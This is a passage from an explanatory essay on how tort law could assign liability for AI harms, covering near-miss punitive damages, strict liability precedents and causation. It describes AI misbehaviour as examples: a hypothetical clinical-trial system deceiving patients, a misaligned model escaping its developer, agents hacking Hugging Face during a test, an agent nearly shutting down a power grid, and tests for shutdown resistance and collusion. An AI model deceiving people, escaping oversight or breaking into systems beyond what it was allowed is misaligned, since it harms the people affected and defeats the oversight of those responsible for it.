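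The elasticity term awards more money for injuries when preventing them would also do more to reduce the uninsurable risk. Suppose 50 of the patients fell ill because the system deceived them, and the other 50 because it misread a unit of measurement and gave them the wrong dose. Precautions that halve the deception injuries would also halve the uninsurable risk, so their elasticity is 1. Precautions that halve the dosing errors would reduce that risk by only 10%, so their elasticity is 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so if N is $2 billion, each deceived patient receives about $33 million and each wrongly dosed patient about $7 million.

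The formula also prevents a company from reducing its total punitive damages just by having fewer victims. If better medical care halved the number of injured patients but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, each remaining patient's share would double, and the company would still owe $2 billion. Halving the catastrophic risk would save the company $1 billion, even if the number of injured patients stayed the same.

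How courts measure CT greatly affects incentives. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests that courts could use the harm the system has actually done, since its owner will presumably withdraw it after the failure. Suppose that when the company deployed the system, the clinical trial accident had a one-in-ten chance of happening. If the court divides by the $10 million of actual harm, the company pays $2 billion one time in ten, so it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. If the court divides by the expected harm of $1 million, each patient receives $200 million and the expected payment equals the risk. The economic argument requires the second method, but the jury must then estimate another probability, and the company owes $20 billion.

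### Who could estimate the risk

Juries are used to valuing injuries, but not to estimating N or the elasticities. Weil suggests that specialists in testing AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, could estimate N one route to catastrophe at a time. For each route, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system could follow it, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. If those estimates were 2% and 1%, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that route would add $200 million to N. The sum over the routes tested is a lower bound on N, because the testers will not have thought of every route. They could also look for general warning signs, such as resistance to being shut down, pursuit of long-term goals, or a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

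Weil's formula has no separate term for agency, so a court would never have to rule on whether a system was an agent. The system's ability to use tools and pursue long-term goals would count as evidence of how probable the harm was. This avoids the sudden doubling in Hanson's formula, but the parties would have to argue about very small probabilities, which may be harder to settle than the definition of an agent.

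The elasticities are even harder to estimate. An expert would have to identify the cheapest way the company could have prevented the deception in the clinical trial, and then estimate how much that measure would have reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Testers could train a copy of the model not to deceive trial participants and then check whether it still deceives people in other settings. The result would be useful evidence of whether the repair was narrow or general, but it would not show whether the repair had reduced the chance of extinction by half or by a tenth.

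Weil wants N to be what a reasonable person would have estimated at deployment, with the information the company had or should have had. But he also argues that juries have an advantage over regulators because they have seen how the system failed. These positions are consistent only if the jury treats the accident as evidence of what the company should have known, and doesn't raise its estimate simply because something went wrong. Weil told AXRP that juries should learn something from the failure but not too much, which is hard to do, particularly with injured patients in the courtroom.

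He expects each side to bring experts. His view that rough awards are good enough if they are right on average may be too relaxed when the experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Suppose juries are equally likely to accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance. The award is then $80 billion or $80 million, about $40 billion on average. A company worth $10 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay about $5 billion. The errors don't cancel out, because bankruptcy limits what the company pays when the award is too high but doesn't make up the shortfall when it is too low.

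Another objection is that the valuations are arbitrary. Tort judgments usually value a death at less than $10 million, partly because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who died. Counting future generations as well could multiply N many times over. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the size of the risk. He is right that regulators need an estimate too, but theirs can often be rougher. A regulator considering a $1 million safety test needs to know only that the test prevents more than $1 million of expected harm, whereas a jury applying Weil's formula has to produce a figure for N.

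Weil accepts that a cruder formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate might be worth having. He told AXRP that a legislature could write one into a statute and require juries to follow it, but he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to design a good one.

### Suppressed, missing and harmless warnings

Near-miss damages give companies a reason to prevent near misses, but a company can do that without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the company can spend $5 million on a filter that stops its system from lying to trial participants but changes nothing else. The patients are safe, nobody sues, and the company never pays the $2 billion, although the larger risk is as great as before. Weil told AXRP that this failure worries him. The elasticity term is meant to guard against it, and does so when some injuries still occur. But if the filter prevents every injury that could lead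 to a lawsuit, the company pays nothing, because the formula divides N among plaintiffs and there are none.

A company may also conceal a near miss. Hanson argues that a firm can't know in advance which near misses will come to light, so it has to prevent them all to avoid the ones that do. That works before the event, but afterwards the company's engineers may know that the system came close to something terrible, and under either formula a written record of this would raise the award. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because lawsuits discourage research into risk. Near-miss damages would probably make the problem worse, since evidence of harm that the system could have done but didn't would also increase what a company owes. Rewarding employees who report near misses might counteract some of this.

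Weil concedes that the method also fails where near misses are so rare that companies don't expect one. He adds in the AXRP interview that the scheme can work with few near misses, or even none, as long as companies expect them. A particular system might go straight from harmless to catastrophic, but a slightly different one might not, and the developer can't tell beforehand which it has built. Some systems might also reveal themselves because they pursue only a narrow goal. The one in the clinical trial may have no reason to avoid getting caught once it has its results. At least some failures do become visible early. Ramakrishnan mentions a misaligned model that escaped from the AI company running it internally and caused mischief outside. Such cases are weak evidence of whether a much more capable system would also reveal itself.

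Some of the most informative near misses hurt nobody. Suppose an agent gets within one step of shutting down a power grid before an engineer happens to notice and disconnects it. Nobody was injured, so nobody has a tort claim to which a court could add punitive damages. If the same agent had also cost a stranger $500, that person could sue, and the company might owe billions. Whether the company pays therefore depends on a chance loss that has almost nothing to do with the risk the agent posed.

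A public authority could fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) provides for enforcement by an attorney general, with civil penalties, so a statute can let someone other than a victim bring a case. To apply a penalty when nobody was hurt, however, the statute has to describe the event that triggers it, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into a power grid's control system. Such a statute still needs a definition, but it defines an event and leaves the product legal.

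### What US courts allow

The first obstacle is that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. In the AXRP interview, Weil compares recklessness to gross negligence, conduct so unreasonable that even an ordinarily careless person would have avoided it. Under this rule, a company that tested its clinical trial system thoroughly and deployed it in good faith would owe no punitive damages. The interview also covers an argument that the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made decades ago, that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one victim in ten sues, that victim should collect ten times the harm, whether or not anyone acted maliciously. Courts did not adopt the idea, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his proposal.

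The Constitution is a separate obstacle, because the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to impose "grossly excessive" punitive awards. The best precedent for near-miss damages is probably the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, had made a claim it knew was worthless against the owner of some drilling rights, to reduce the royalties it owed. The owner lost $19,000 in legal costs. The jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much, and the Court let the award stand. Three justices reasoned that juries could consider the harm the scheme would have done if it had succeeded, possibly millions of dollars. They also considered the possible harm to other victims if similar conduct were not deterred.

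Their opinion repeats an example from the West Virginia court, in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars. Hanson's and Weil's reasoning is very similar. But the man with the gun was reckless and TXO was dishonest, so neither case supports punishing a company that took care.

Later decisions made large awards harder to defend. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a car buyer whose loss was $4,000. It told lower courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compared with civil penalties for similar conduct. It also held that defendants are entitled to fair notice of how severe a penalty might be.

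The U.S. Supreme Court applied these tests in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer had refused to settle claims against its customer for $50,000, lost at trial, and told him and his wife to put their house up for sale. A jury awarded the couple $145 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge later set their compensation at $1 million. The Court struck down the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A higher ratio might be acceptable when an especially bad act does little economic damage or when an injury is hard to detect. When the compensation is substantial, the limit might be as low as one to one.

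Both formulas quickly exceed the usual limit of nine to one. In the Hanson example, two conditions produce punitive damages of seven times the harm, and a third raises this to fifteen. If the third condition is "agentic", whether the award is constitutional could depend on how "agent" is defined. Weil's $20 million for each patient is 200 times the compensation. Under the usual limit, the 100 patients could collect at most $90 million in punitive damages in total, less than 5% of the $2 billion risk.

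The Utah Supreme Court had justified the $145 million partly on the ground that State Farm's conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. To an economist, that is a good reason for a large multiplier. The U.S. Supreme Court's answer is particularly discouraging, because it said the low chance of punishment had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered.

The most direct conflict is with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). A smoker's widow won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court held, five to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also explained that its earlier decisions allowed juries to consider only potential harm to the plaintiff. Juries may consider risk to the general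 public only as evidence that the conduct was especially reprehensible. Almost all of Weil's N is potential harm to people outside the lawsuit.

Weil's supporters could try to distinguish the case. Philip Morris risked paying twice for the same injuries because the other Oregon smokers might have had claims of their own. That risk doesn't arise with a catastrophe that didn't happen, since nobody will ever sue over it. Weil's formula also gives each plaintiff only a share of N, which could keep several juries from each awarding the full amount if they all use the same figures. But the majority also objected that the jury would have to speculate about how many other victims there were and how badly they had suffered, and a jury would have to speculate much more to estimate the cost of human extinction.

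### What a statute could change

A state legislature could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness, for AI cases or for all cases, because statutes override judge-made law. It could also enact Hanson's formula, or a simplified version of Weil's, and choose where the money goes. A published formula would give companies notice of what they might owe. Weil thinks this might resolve much of the main constitutional worry raised in the AXRP interview, that companies could not have foreseen such awards.

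Notice would not resolve the other objections. A statute can't override the Due Process Clause, so a company that knew the formula in advance could still argue that a 200-to-1 award was excessive or that it punished the company for risks to strangers. The legislature could make such awards easier to defend by authorising large civil penalties for the same conduct. In the State Farm case, the most relevant penalty in Utah was a $10,000 fine, which made the $145 million award look excessive. A federal statute would also remove the concern that one state's jury was setting policy for the others. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a ban on cigarettes as an example of such a policy, and an award large enough to take an AI system off the market would be similar.

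The government could collect the charge itself, as a penalty. It would then represent the public whose lives were at risk, so the rule against punishing harm to strangers would apply less clearly. But the Constitution prohibits excessive fines, so the government would still have to defend its estimate of the catastrophe. No statute can make a company pay more than it owns. Some states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so the company would have to pay the whole sum itself.

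## How courts have decided which activities carry strict liability

Judges have been deciding which activities carry strict liability since the 1860s, usually without a statute that lists them. Their decisions are probably the best evidence of how courts would treat AI agents if legislators didn't specify which kinds carry strict liability.

### From a flooded mine to a leaking pipe

In 1860, water from a new reservoir at a Lancashire mill broke into disused mine shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal workings. John Rylands, the mill owner, had hired apparently competent contractors and did not know about the shafts, so Fletcher could not show that Rylands had been careless. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still ruled for Fletcher. It approved a rule that people who bring onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must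 keep it in "at their peril".

Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural". He may have meant only that someone had put the water there. Later judges took the term to mean unusual, so strict liability came to depend on what was common at the time. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), an overflowing washbasin ruined a tenant's stock on a lower floor, and the court considered plumbing an ordinary use of the building.

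*Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) is closer to the position of an AI developer whose system fails in an unexpected way. A tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent for years, and the solvent seeped into the ground and travelled 1.3 miles to a water company's borehole. The House of Lords thought that storing chemicals in bulk was almost a textbook non-natural use, even in an industrial village that needed the jobs. The water company still lost, because nobody at the time of the spills could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage. AI developers could try the same defence, but each public incident weakens it. In a comment on criminal liability quoted by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, Ryan Calo said that proving someone could have anticipated a break-in by an AI model "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

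In *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), a council's water pipe to a block of flats leaked, an embankment collapsed, and a gas company spent about £94,000 protecting its exposed main. The House of Lords held that piping water to flats was an ordinary use of land. Lord Bingham would have limited the *Rylands* rule to uses of land that are extraordinary for their time and place, and that the defendant should have recognised as exceptionally dangerous if anything escaped. Lord Hoffmann said the lawyers could not find a reported case since the Second World War in which a claimant had won under the rule. Australia's highest court had already absorbed it into negligence in 1994.

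Deven Desai, who teaches business law at Georgia Tech, starts from *Rylands* in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). He imagines a company that builds AI software meant to stay in a sandbox, a space closed off from the rest of a network, and then loses control of it. The comparison is attractive because the company was trying to keep something in. A claim in England would struggle, though, because the rule protects interests in land and, under *Transco*, does not cover personal injury. Courts would have to extend the rule considerably to cover a fitness studio whose records an agent had corrupted from a rented server.

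### The American test

American courts extended the idea well beyond neighbouring land. Many now consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts are free to depart from it, and some still use the 1977 version, which has six factors to weigh. Under section 20 of the newer one, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

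- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care
- it is not in common usage.

A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or because the harm would be enormous. "Everyone involved" includes the victim, so if the fitness studio had not fixed a well-known security flaw in its booking software, an AI company could argue that ordinary care by the studio would have removed most of the risk.

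Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced AI fits the category. He writes that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails on such complex systems will always be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful a company is. His main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform that OpenAI's agents hacked during a test. But he also writes that OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards, which makes it a poor example of a risk that remains despite reasonable care. Weil sees reasonable grounds for a negligence claim in the same incident, according to Sina's *当AI失控，谁来担责？* (2026), a Chinese version of an *MIT Technology Review* article. He thinks OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and watched the agents more closely. If those measures would have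 stopped the break-in, it is weak evidence for strict liability. A plaintiff can argue both negligence and strict liability, but good evidence for one tends to weaken the case for the other.

There is also no settled view of what reasonable care with an AI agent is. A court can estimate the risk that remains after careful blasting because people have long experience of it. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that victims should not have to prove fault, because AI's creators admit they don't know what good or harm their technology can do. That is a sensible reason for a legislature to adopt strict liability, but it fits section 20 less well, because the section requires a foreseeable risk and an admission of ignorance doesn't establish one. Specific warnings would help a plaintiff more. Desai points to the many pages on the risks of frontier models in the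 documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing.

The word "physical" may also limit the rule. Porcaro concedes that the case is not a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally identified these activities by the danger of injury and property damage rather than financial loss or stolen data. He thinks the doctrine could stretch, especially where a hack has physical effects. An agent that shut down hospital equipment would pose no difficulty here. The fitness studio's $30,000 in lost income would probably fall outside the rule, and it isn't clear that corrupted booking records count as damaged property.

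### Can something that millions of people use be uncommon?

Driving kills many people even when drivers are careful, but most US states do not impose strict liability for it, because nearly everyone drives. Ramakrishnan stresses that common usage was only one of six factors in the 1977 Restatement but rules out strict liability in the newer version.

Courts have two ways of judging whether an activity is in common usage, and the two give different answers for AI. One is to count the people who carry on the activity. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), a shell at a public fireworks display flew sideways and injured spectators. Washington's Supreme Court held that such displays were not in common usage because few people put them on, although many watch them. By that reasoning, developing the most advanced AI would not be in common usage, because only a handful of companies do it, although many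 customers use the AI they develop.

The other way is to look at how many people the activity reaches. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of a company that supplies electricity or gas to a town. Although only one company does it, the activity is in common usage because the wires or pipes run into most buildings. AI agents seem closer to electricity than to fireworks. Companies already use them for programming, research and customer service, and a customer of a booking assistant personally directs it, while a spectator at a fireworks display does not direct the fireworks.

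Desai accepts that common usage is a "hitch" and would focus on rogue AI that most people have no access to. That focus may work for an experimental model inside a laboratory, but perhaps not for long. Ramakrishnan expects highly dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build such models, and he thinks calling them abnormal will become steadily harder. A similar change happened with aviation, which the first Restatement treated as ultrahazardous in 1938. As flying became safer and more ordinary, most American courts came to require proof of negligence, even when a plane crashed onto someone's house.

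AI agents might become common without becoming safer. If a hundred times as many companies ran agents and the risk per agent stayed the same, total harm would rise a hundredfold while the legal case for strict liability weakened. Shavell's work on activity levels recommends the reverse, and in a 2018 article he called limiting strict liability to uncommon activities a "mistaken restriction". Judges may have other reasons for the restriction, such as the view that people who impose similar risks on one another have no special complaint, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a studio owner who never uses an agent.

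### Training, releasing or running

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how heavily strict liability can depend on how a court defines the activity. American Cyanamid, a manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, into a railway tank car that leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the railway that ran the yard had to pay about $981,000 for the clean-up. The railway argued that the manufacturer was strictly liable for shipping such a chemical through a city.

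Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, disagreed. He reasoned that the law asks whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, not whether a substance is, so the court had to consider the shipping of acrylonitrile by rail through populated areas. Someone had probably been careless with the tank car, and proper inspection and maintenance would have prevented the leak, so he considered negligence law adequate. Routing the chemical around cities would have meant longer journeys, sometimes on worse track. Posner also noted that a manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands.

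He also worried about where the category would end. Acrylonitrile was 53rd on a list of the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes, and the railway's lawyer conceded that strict liability for it would imply strict liability for the 52 above it. A court that held one AI capability abnormally dangerous would face the same problem with other capabilities, which have no agreed ranking.

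Training a frontier model is certainly uncommon by any measure. But training alone rarely hurts anyone outside the company, and Posner's remark about manufacturers would cover most of what happens later. Strict liability for uncommon activities fits accidents in which a model escapes during the developer's own tests. It would be most useful there because product liability probably doesn't cover unsold models.

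If a court instead defines the activity as releasing a model, the relevant precedents are cases about dangerous goods. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have generally refused to hold sellers and distributors, as opposed to users, strictly liable under this doctrine. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gun manufacturer, an Oregon court held that the danger had to be "inherent in the activity itself" and could not come from improper use. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download looks a lot like a seller, while one that hosts an agent looks less like a seller because the agent runs on the developer's own computers. If courts accepted that distinction, strict liability would apply to hosted agents but not downloadable ones, even though hosting leaves better records and lets the company withdraw a dangerous model.

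The third possibility, defining the activity as running an agent without supervision, picks the defendant closest to the harm and avoids the cases about sellers. But it rules out a precaution before the court has considered whether precautions work. Suppose a person checking each step would have stopped the break-in at the fitness studio. If the activity is running an agent, the risk does not survive reasonable care, and the studio owner has a negligence case. The risk does survive if the activity is running an agent unsupervised, because the definition excludes the check. The court would also have to decide whether a user who ticked "approve all" had supervised anything, the same question that made a ban hard to draft. It might also find that the man who wanted a place in the class was the person carrying on the activity, which would make him the defendant.

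Posner distinguished an earlier case, *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), in which a petrol trailer broke loose from a truck and killed a driver when it ignited. One reason for strict liability there was that the fire had destroyed any evidence of carelessness. Posner's reasoning suggests that courts might be more willing to impose strict liability when an agent left no logs, because its victims could make the same argument.

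### Elephants, camels and known bad behaviour

For wild animals, judges instead classified whole species. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species pays for the harm it does, and an English court put elephants in that class in 1890. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at Bullu, a trained circus elephant on her way to the ring. She went after the dog, knocked over a booth and injured a performer inside. Justice Devlin accepted that Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable because elephants as a species were classed as dangerous.

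Camels were harder to classify. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), a camel bit a zoo visitor, and the Court of Appeal decided that camels were domestic animals after hearing evidence that none lived in the wild. Parliament then passed the Animals Act 1971, which made the test depend partly on whether people commonly domesticate the species in the British Isles. When an actress later fell off a camel in a race and sued, the court held that camels were a dangerous species.

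Classifying animals by species produces some odd results, but it lets a circus know in advance whether it is strictly liable for its elephants. One ruling covers every elephant, and courts do not need a general theory of dangerous animals. This works because elephants change little from one decade to the next. Developers replace their AI models every few months, whereas a lawsuit can take years, so a ruling would often concern a model that nobody uses any more, and the next defendant would argue that its own model was different. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a species would be, since chatbots and agents can share a model.

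A related American rule on tame animals may be a better fit. Dogs as a class are not abnormally dangerous, but owners become strictly liable if they know, or have reason to know, that their particular dog has dangerous tendencies unusual for its kind. A court could adapt this rule to a developer whose own tests had shown a model breaking into computers to finish its tasks. The developer would then be liable for later break-ins however careful it had been, and the court would only have to compare the model with similar ones, not decide whether it was an agent. The drawback, which Ramakrishnan raises about liability in general, is that companies may prefer not to find out whether their models are dangerous. The "reason to know" standard reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because outsiders would have to show what a test would have found.

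### Which harms the category covers

When a court classifies an activity as abnormally dangerous, strict liability covers only harm from the risk that made it so. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles from a mink farm frightened mother mink, and they killed their young. Washington's Supreme Court ruled against the farmer because blasting carries strict liability for the risk of flying rock and violent vibration, not the risk of frightening mink. Weil states the same rule for AI, under which the company would be liable for foreseeable harms that arise from the activity's "inherently dangerous nature".

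The court therefore has to describe the danger as well as the activity. If agents are abnormally dangerous because they can break into computer systems, the studio's corrupted records seem to come from that danger, but a wrong answer about opening hours doesn't. Weil's main reason for calling advanced AI abnormally dangerous, however, is the risk of human extinction. On a strict reading of the mink case, a break-in at a fitness studio is not the harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous. Weil could reply that the real danger is a system that pursues its goal by means nobody authorised, and that the break-in and human extinction are both examples of it. That description seems fair, but a court that adopted it would again be close to having to define an agent.

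Devlin took a broader view of liability for animals. He thought that a person who woke to find an escaped tiger on the bed and had a heart attack should recover damages, even if the tiger's intentions were "quite amiable". A court that took this view would not be much concerned with exactly how an AI agent caused harm.

### Would an American court include AI?

Newman (2026) found in *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees Are a Messy New Legal Frontier* that lawyers were still calling the matter unsettled after the summer's hacking incidents. Weil argues that courts "can and should" treat creating powerful systems that nobody understands as abnormally dangerous, though he doesn't expect this to follow from mechanically applying existing doctrine and has called it a significant extension of the law. By October 2026 he was proposing three legal changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue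 AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Desai is more optimistic about current law. He thinks AI programs "likely fit" the doctrine, but warns that it might still fail to compensate victims properly.

The 1977 Restatement clearly supports Calo's doubt that courts would impose strict liability on AI they see as socially useful, because it lists an activity's value to the community as one of the six factors. Section 20 of the newer version leaves value out, but judges could still consider it when they choose how to describe an activity or decide what counts as common usage. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues more broadly that if strict liability is only a policy tool for "extraordinary" dangers, decision-makers are free to call the activities they favour ordinary, in effect subsidising them.

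For agents that ordinary customers use, Calo is probably right. A plaintiff must overcome four independent obstacles: common usage, the reluctance to apply the doctrine to sellers, the focus on physical harm, and the likelihood that someone was simply careless. The case for strict liability would be much stronger if a model broke out of a developer's own test and damaged physical equipment.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes that courts ask three questions about products and services that cause physical harm: what kind of risk is left over, who can reduce it, and who can insure it. Financial advice from an AI fails this test because the remaining risk is market risk, which hits everyone at once and which no insurer can cover. These questions are easier to answer than whether something is "abnormal", and they relate directly to the reasons for making a company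 pay. The largest AI catastrophes might also be uninsurable, which is a drawback for supporters of strict liability.

### Easier than defining an agent, but only afterwards

None of these tests requires a judge to define an agent, and judges can put off the hard cases, so their task is easier than drafting a ban. But a company can't be sure before it deploys an agent whether it would be strictly liable, because the result depends on how lawyers describe the activity after an accident. Liability for blasting and for keeping elephants became predictable because many similar cases came up over a long period. Liability for fireworks did not, even with long experience. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to treat a properly run display as ultrahazardous, and decades later Washington's highest court reached the opposite result.

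Tort law is mostly state law, so states could also disagree about AI. They have already disagreed about the separate question of what counts as a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Mindy Duffourc reports that one online gambling application was a product in one state but not in another.

Uncertainty about whether strict liability applies also weakens the incentive to be careful, though it can still leave some. Suppose the hospital software company from before can pay for a $100 million accident. Its yearly profit was $8 million without engineers (5% risk) and $6 million with them (1% risk). Let s be the chance that courts would apply strict liability, and assume the company expects to defeat any negligence claim if they don't. It expects to keep 8 − 5s million dollars without engineers and 6 −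 s million with them, so it hires them only if s is above 50%. If its lawyers are persuaded by Calo's view that s is 20%, the company expects to keep $7 million without engineers and $5.8 million with them. Approving only changes to life-support equipment, which earned $7 million with a 1.5% risk, becomes worthwhile once s passes about 29%.

The courts can clarify the law only if somebody sues. Hugging Face could have brought an early test case, but Sina reports that its chief executive said the company lacked the money and resources. Weil commented on the episode that the right rules matter even when the stakes of a particular case look modest, because the expectation of liability changes how laboratories behave. A statute could create that expectation sooner, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would for catastrophic harm, but its drafters would have to decide in advance how to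 describe the activity, which courts have been able to leave open.

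## How courts trace harm from an autonomous system to a company

Under strict liability, the owner of the fitness studio would not have to prove fault, but would still have to connect a company to the loss. The company can argue that the loss would have happened without its system, that a later human choice was the real cause, or that the law does not compensate for this kind of loss. The best-known decisions so far concern chatbots, hiring software, a car and a search engine, so they are only indirect evidence of how courts will treat agents.

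### Showing that the system made the difference

The studio's logs may show which account broke in and what commands it ran. If they show only that the intruder was one of two booking assistants run by different deployers, the owner could cite *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one shot hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose it was. California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. That rule would probably not help the owner if the intruder was a model that thousands of people had downloaded, since nearly all of them did nothing wrong.

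The owner must also show what would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is much easier under strict liability. Suppose the assistant had a 10% chance of breaking in whenever a class was full, and a test that the deployer skipped would have cut this to 6%. After a break-in, there is a 40% chance that the test would have prevented it. A civil claimant normally has to show that the chance is above 50%, so a negligence claim based on the skipped test fails every time, even though skipping it caused four in ten break-ins. Under strict liability, the owner has to prove only that the assistant broke in.

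Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination in 2023. In that case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin of a federal trial court in California provisionally let other applicants join a nationwide age discrimination claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 have done so.

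Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up this group of applicants. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so the software could have raised the rejection rate considerably without producing a new kind of outcome. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

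Causation is harder to prove because AI models are opaque. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a claimant must prove that a specific AI decision caused the harm, though even the system's makers may be unable to interpret its decisions. The law professor Anat Lior argues that courts can infer responsibility without knowing how the model reached its decision. A court can already hold a delivery company liable for a driver's wrong turn without knowing what the driver was thinking.

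The Workday case gives her some support. In March 2026 Lin dismissed a cancer survivor's disability claim because the complaint contained no facts about how the software discriminated, according to HR Dive (2026). The plaintiffs' next complaint pointed to data the software used, such as employment gaps and medical leave, which often go with illness. The law firm FMG Law reports that the court let the disability theories go ahead in June. A plausible account of the software's inputs and outputs was enough for the claim to proceed, though the plaintiffs still have to prove it. Lior's reply seems stronger for something like the studio break-in, where logs can show what the agent did and nobody needs to know why, than for a discrimination case, where the dispute is largely about why.

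### When a person acts after the machine

A later human act sometimes relieves a company of liability. Courts ask, roughly, whether that act was one of the dangers that made the company's conduct risky. If the booking assistant leaves the studio's database open to the internet and a thief copies the members' card numbers, the company stays liable, because theft is the obvious danger of an open database.

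*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest AI-related example of a careless later act. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

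The plaintiffs said the car was defective because it did not block Autopilot on that road, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee was overriding the car's safety systems by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. That argument concerns factual cause as well as blame. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, so McGee's carelessness reduced Tesla's share without ending its liability. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the Chamber's brief lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

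Claimants have a harder case when the harm results from a person's deliberate act. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that the company's chatbot had contributed to the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in 2024 at the age of 14. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which usually ends the liability of others. In 2025 the trial court let her product liability claim proceed for defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. A trial might have shown how a jury treats a user's deliberate act after long conversations with a chatbot. But the company, its two founders and Google settled in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the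 court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

The person who acts after an AI agent may have been hired by it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. One agent posted a job to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a door in Barcelona. Suppose the booking assistant hired a locksmith to open the studio's office. A locksmith who believed the job was genuine would not have chosen to burgle anyone, so the work probably wouldn't break the chain of causation between the agent and the loss. If the locksmith knew the job wasn't genuine, the company would have a much better defence.

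### Blaming the machine

Krook traces the worry about unpredictable machines to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap". Matthias argued that it is hard to hold a manufacturer responsible for machine behaviour it cannot foresee or control. He concluded that society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. Krook thinks AI agents widen the gap because developers, deployers, users and other agents may all contribute to one outcome.

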